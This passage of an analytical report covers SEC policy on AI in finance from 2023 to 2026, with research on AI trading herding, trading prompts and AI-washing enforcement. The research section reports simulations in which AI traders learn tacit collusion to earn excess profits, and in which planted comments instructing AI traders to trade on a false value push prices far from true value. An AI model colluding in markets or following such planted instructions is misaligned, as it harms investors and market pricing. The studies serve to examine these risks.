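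Uyeda's legal objection was about notice. After the comment period, a US agency can adopt a rule that differs from its proposal if the final version is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Uyeda accused the SEC of repeatedly putting "somewhat outlandish components" in proposals, letting commenters spend their effort on those, and then adopting rules whose details the public had never fully seen. He cited his statement on money-market funds from two weeks earlier.

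This objection also affected supporters who wanted a narrower rule. The SEC could probably have narrowed the definition without starting again, but the more it changed, the stronger Uyeda's objection would have become. The Cato Institute asked the SEC to publish a new proposal if it made substantial revisions.

### The advisory committee's vote

The SEC also heard criticism from its own Investor Advisory Committee, which called for narrower definitions in a draft recommendation because the proposed ones might limit investors' choices (Nelson, 2023). Three commissioners disagreed publicly over whether the draft gave enough weight to retail investors' concerns.

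The committee voted on 7 March 2024. Gensler told its members that robo-advisers and similar technology must consider only investors' interests, according to SIFMA's *Securities and Exchanges Commission (SEC): Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). The committee nevertheless recommended narrowing some definitions and putting more emphasis on disclosure, as Powell (2024) reported in *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC's predictive analytics proposal*. Members who voted against the recommendations thought they shifted attention too far from neutralizing conflicts.

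The SEC's minutes (2024) record 17 votes in favour. They also record dissenting remarks from Cristina Martin Firvida, who headed the SEC's Office of the Investor Advocate, and Leslie Van Buskirk, who had been NASAA's president-elect when NASAA commented on the proposal. Peirce (2024) wanted the committee to allow more time for public deliberation and questioned the late changes to its draft.

The vote did not bind the SEC, but it shows that concern about the rule's breadth extended beyond the firms that would have had to comply. However, the committee was not independent of the industry. Paul Roye, one of the two people who presented the recommendation, was an executive at the fund manager Capital Research.

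### Uyeda's view from 2023 to 2026

Uyeda gave a fuller account of AI's benefits at NASAA's annual meeting on 10 September 2023, a month before the association endorsed the proposal he had opposed. He said firms were using AI to trade, manage portfolios, cut costs and detect fraud. He also suggested that regulators use it to organize filings and spot signs of fraud. According to *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Cites Benefits of AI for Financial Markets and Regulators*, he argued that "thoughtful regulators will consider methods for risks to be mitigated, rather than prohibited". XBRL International's *Modernising investor protection for the AI era* (2023) adds that he wanted regulators to work closely with firms to understand the technology.

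In his opening remarks at the SEC's AI roundtable on 27 March 2025, Uyeda, by then acting chairman, again called for technology-neutral regulation and criticized duplicative, quickly outdated rules. But he also said that if AI created gaps in regulation, the SEC had a responsibility to address them or provide guidance. He wanted the agency to collect data and evidence first. This position is more open to new regulation than "wholly unnecessary", though he still did not specify the gaps.

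Peirce, who had suggested a roundtable in her 2023 dissent, criticized the proposal more harshly. In *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence* (2025), she said the SEC had fallen victim to "sensationalism" when it tried to regulate predictive data analytics. She accepted that AI might pose risks to investors or markets, but wanted the SEC to identify a specific problem before writing a rule. In *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry* (2025), Crenshaw took credit for the idea of the event and acknowledged that many commenters had found the proposal's scope inappropriate.

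On 9 November 2026, Uyeda opened another SEC roundtable, on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence" (Newsroom America, *SEC's Uyeda Opens Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). The SEC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including tools that financial firms already have, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, attributes the new name to President Trump. At the roundtable, the SEC planned to discuss how firms use the technology, what risks and costs it brings, and how the agency could support its use.

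In his 2023 dissent, Uyeda acknowledged that AI had a "potential dark side" and could harm "market integrity", but complained that the proposal dealt instead with conflicts of interest, which the SEC had already covered. He did not explain what he meant by market integrity. The term often refers to fraud and manipulation, so the remark is weak evidence that he agreed with Gensler about herding.

Uyeda and Peirce did not mention herding in their dissents or in their remarks at the 2025 roundtable, where Crenshaw asked whether AI created systemic risks. No direct answer from either of them to Gensler's herding argument has been found. Their votes against the rule can't be read as an answer, since the rule would not have addressed herding.

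## The evidence on herding, trading prompts and AI washing

### Herding and shared models

Researchers have since tested parts of Gensler's argument about herding, mostly by having AI models trade in simulated markets. The most reassuring result comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve System economists who give their own views in the paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, using language models instead of people.

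The traders deal in one asset, which starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Traders who buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one are using their own information. Those who would make the same trade on either signal are ignoring it, and are herding if that trade follows the majority. In one version of the game, everyone knows there is news about the asset. In the other, the market maker who sets the price is unsure whether there is any, so the price lags behind the news and following the crowd can be profitable.

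| Share of decisions | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, news certain | 5% | 0% |
| Herded, news uncertain | 6% | 0% |

The professionals rarely herded either, so the models had little room to improve on them. The models also avoided herding partly by mistake, because they mostly ignored what the other traders' actions implied. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. The asset was worth 83 even to a trader with a bad signal, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 valued it at 30 and would have sold. Hansen and Lee (2026) report in conference slides that after they told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions. A firm that trades for profit would probably try to teach its model when to herd, too.

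The experiment also gives each trader a separate signal, whereas Gensler feared that firms would receive the same one. Three of the four models followed their signal in every decision when the news was uncertain. A thousand copies of such a model would all sell if given the same signal to sell, without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say model monoculture is not their focus. Their result is evidence against the fear that AI will follow crowds as people did with GameStop, but it hardly affects Gensler's argument. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

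Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, came closer to testing Gensler's claim. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the asset's value, recent price movements and analysts' views. From each model's trades they removed the part that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the remainders were. If the remainders were independent, they would cancel out in a large market. If they have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* traders is

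ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*.

Adding traders shrinks the second term but not the first. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the first term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, and whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. With only 21 pairs, this is not conclusive, but it supports Gensler's warning that traders would act alike and undermines his explanation, which was that a few suppliers would dominate. If the best models from rival companies also behave alike, a market with a dozen suppliers could still be a monoculture, and a regulator who only counted suppliers would miss it.

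Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. In another version, every AI trader also read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. This fits Gensler's point that shared data can be as dangerous as a shared model. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how well the models follow instructions, and nobody tested whether human traders would have resisted them.

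Whether concentration makes a crash worse is a separate question. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage the savings of many clients, using stock returns from 1990 to 2022. Kohli first asked how many truly independent investors such a crowd amounts to. For a large number of clients, the answer is

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*)].

Here *h* is the share of an agent's view that is particular to its client, and *c* is the share of the rest that all models have in common. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.48. *H* measures concentration among suppliers, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a monopoly. One company had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66 and the formula's result 2.0, so millions of clients would have about as much diversity of opinion as two people. Spreading the clients evenly over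 very many suppliers would raise the result only to 3.5.

Yet in Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling did not increase with concentration. The shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The joint selling came from automatic rules that cut clients' holdings when prices became volatile or losses passed 15 percent. Together, varying these rules between clients, spreading trades over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading reduced the worst sell-offs by 63 percent. Using more suppliers made almost no difference, although it limited the damage if somebody compromised one of them.

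This is a useful warning against treating supplier concentration as the whole problem, but it is a weak test of Gensler's scenario. Kohli's agents make only small adjustments around a fixed target for each client's share of stocks, so a shared model can't move every client out of the market, which is what Gensler was worried about.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, studied 99.5 million real portfolio holdings that 10,957 US institutional managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. However, they infer how widely managers use AI from how alike portfolios have become, and portfolios could also become more alike if managers moved closer to the same stock indexes. They therefore assume part of what they need to show. Most of the data also predates the language models that Gensler had in mind.

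Gensler and Bailey also suggested in 2020 that models at different firms might learn to coordinate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that this can happen in a simulation. The simulated traders knew an asset's value and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. Without communicating, they learned to hold back, which earned them more than they would have earned by competing. In some markets, they kept this up by punishing large price moves with a period of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits. In markets with a lot of random trading, they gave up aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never learned that those strategies were better.

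Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these traders made none. His objection to the word is fair, but the traders still made extra profits. The harm was thinner trading and less accurate prices, so the finding supports Gensler and Bailey on coordination but does not show that coordination would cause a crash. All the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues think helps collusion but is not essential to it.

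There is less evidence on how much finance itself depends on a few suppliers. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44 percent of those the firms named, but only 17 percent of the firms' uses of AI involved foundation models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence. Kohli cites a 2025 estimate that three providers received 88 percent of companies' spending on language models, but the estimate covers all industries.

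Investors already depend on at least one provider. Trading volume fell markedly when ChatGPT was offline, especially in shares of companies with recent news, according to a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao described in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). This supports Gensler's later warning about outages. But prices moved less during the outages, so losing the service did not cause the kind of disorder he feared.

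### Trading prompts and existing law

The evidence on trading prompts is more direct, because regulators have run randomized experiments on people. In 2022 the Ontario Securities Commission published one in which about 2,400 Canadians traded with pretend money on a simulated platform. Those who received points of negligible value for trading made 39 percent more trades than the control group. Those who saw a list of the most-traded stocks traded those stocks 14 percent more. The FCA published a larger experiment in 2024, with more than 9,000 participants. Push notifications and prize draws each increased the number of trades by just over 10 percent, and people with low financial literacy were among those most affected.

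These results support Gensler's claim that design features change how people trade. They also fit Peirce's view that investors are not "powerless pawns", since an increase of a tenth means someone who would have made ten trades makes eleven. Both can be right, because small effects add up over millions of customers. But the experiments used pretend money, which may make people more careless than they would be with their savings, and extra trades are not always bad. The experiments also gave everyone in a group the same features, so they did not test Gensler's more specific claim that software would learn which prompt works on each person and use it for the firm's benefit.

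They do suggest that Uyeda's "perceived gap" is real. A prize draw or points scheme doesn't name a security, so it is hard to call it a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. NASAA's model rule might not cover it either, because the broker isn't promoting a particular security, strategy or account. The rule would probably cover the list of most-traded stocks, which had a smaller effect than the points.

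Brokers have since gone well beyond prompts and begun to offer AI agents that trade for retail customers. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about these agents. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they asked for the agency's view of brokerage and advice delivered by such agents, and said it raised serious questions about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers". Demand for AI advice is already broad. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions.

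Existing law may handle some of these agents better than it handles prompts. If a broker's own agent chooses a stock for a customer, the broker will struggle to argue that it made no recommendation, which supports Uyeda's case that the 2019 rules are enough. The law is harder to apply when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account. The broker can say that it only carried out an order, and the company that built the agent may not be registered as a broker or an adviser. The 2023 proposal would not have solved this problem either, because its duties applied only to brokers and advisers.

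### AI washing

Gensler and Uyeda came closest to agreeing on AI washing, because laws that both supported cover false claims about AI. In December 2023 Gensler compared it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are, and told businesses not to do it. In the Yale speech two months later, he said companies needed a reasonable basis for their claims about AI and should disclose that basis to investors.

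The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. It alleged that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' personal data in AI models that picked investments, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both settled, agreeing to pay $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). In June 2024, SEC staff said that existing disclosure requirements could cover AI, and that they would check whether companies described the risks specific to them and had grounds for their claims.

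None of this needed a new rule, and the work continued after Gensler left. In February 2025 Uyeda, as acting chairman, announced a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers, whose priorities included fraud committed with AI. In April, near the end of Uyeda's time as acting chairman, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did so by hand. The case supports Uyeda's and Peirce's argument that the SEC could pursue bad actors with its existing powers, but it doesn't show that those powers are enough for conflicts of interest, where a firm may harm customers without saying anything false.

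Commissioners were less willing to tell companies what they must disclose about AI. On 4 December 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC require companies to define what they mean by AI and to disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do. Companies would also have to report any material effects of AI on their operations and customers, meaning effects important to a reasonable investor's decision. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

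The committee's main argument was that current disclosures are too inconsistent to compare. According to Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it cited figures showing that only 40 percent of S&P 500 companies made AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclosed anything about board oversight, while 60 percent saw AI as a material risk. If those figures are right, some companies that considered the risk material were not telling investors about it, even though existing rules might already require them to.

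Uyeda responded cautiously in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*. He called it pragmatic to build on existing disclosure rules and agreed that investors' need for information about AI might grow. But he thought companies would struggle to distinguish AI from ordinary automation, or to separate its effects from those of the rest of the business. He also worried about the cost to small companies and warned against using securities law as a "backdoor attempt to regulate AI".

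The warning applies best to the part about board oversight, since a company that has to describe its oversight may feel obliged to create some. It applies less well to the rest, because telling investors about a material effect does not restrict how a company uses AI. Uyeda's objection about definitions is also weaker than it was in 2023, because one of the committee's options was to let each company supply its own definition, though that would make companies harder to compare.

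Peirce cared less about comparison. At a committee meeting in early 2025, according to Souchet's *SEC Advisory Committee Focuses on AI*, she said the goal should be clear disclosure, "not homogenization for its own sake". In December she questioned whether AI disclosures needed to "force conformity" when industries use AI differently. This is consistent with her 2023 defence of disclosure, because she wanted companies to decide what was material instead of following a list. But her approach leaves investors dependent on each company's judgement, and on the SEC to act when that judgement is dishonest. Atkins also urged the commission to resist "prescriptive disclosure requirements", so the recommendation had little chance of becoming a rule.

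Relying on existing law makes enforcement more important, and the SEC has been doing less of it. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, a continued decline. The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, and the total does not show how many concerned AI.

David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on 30 October that the SEC was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. Investors were by then worried about an AI bubble and circular deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Woodcock said the agency did not want to impede innovation, but that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to disclose material risks (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Reuters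 named no company under examination. Woodcock also said that brokers need procedures to protect retail investors, but he was talking about scams that AI has made cheaper to run, not about the brokers' own trading prompts.
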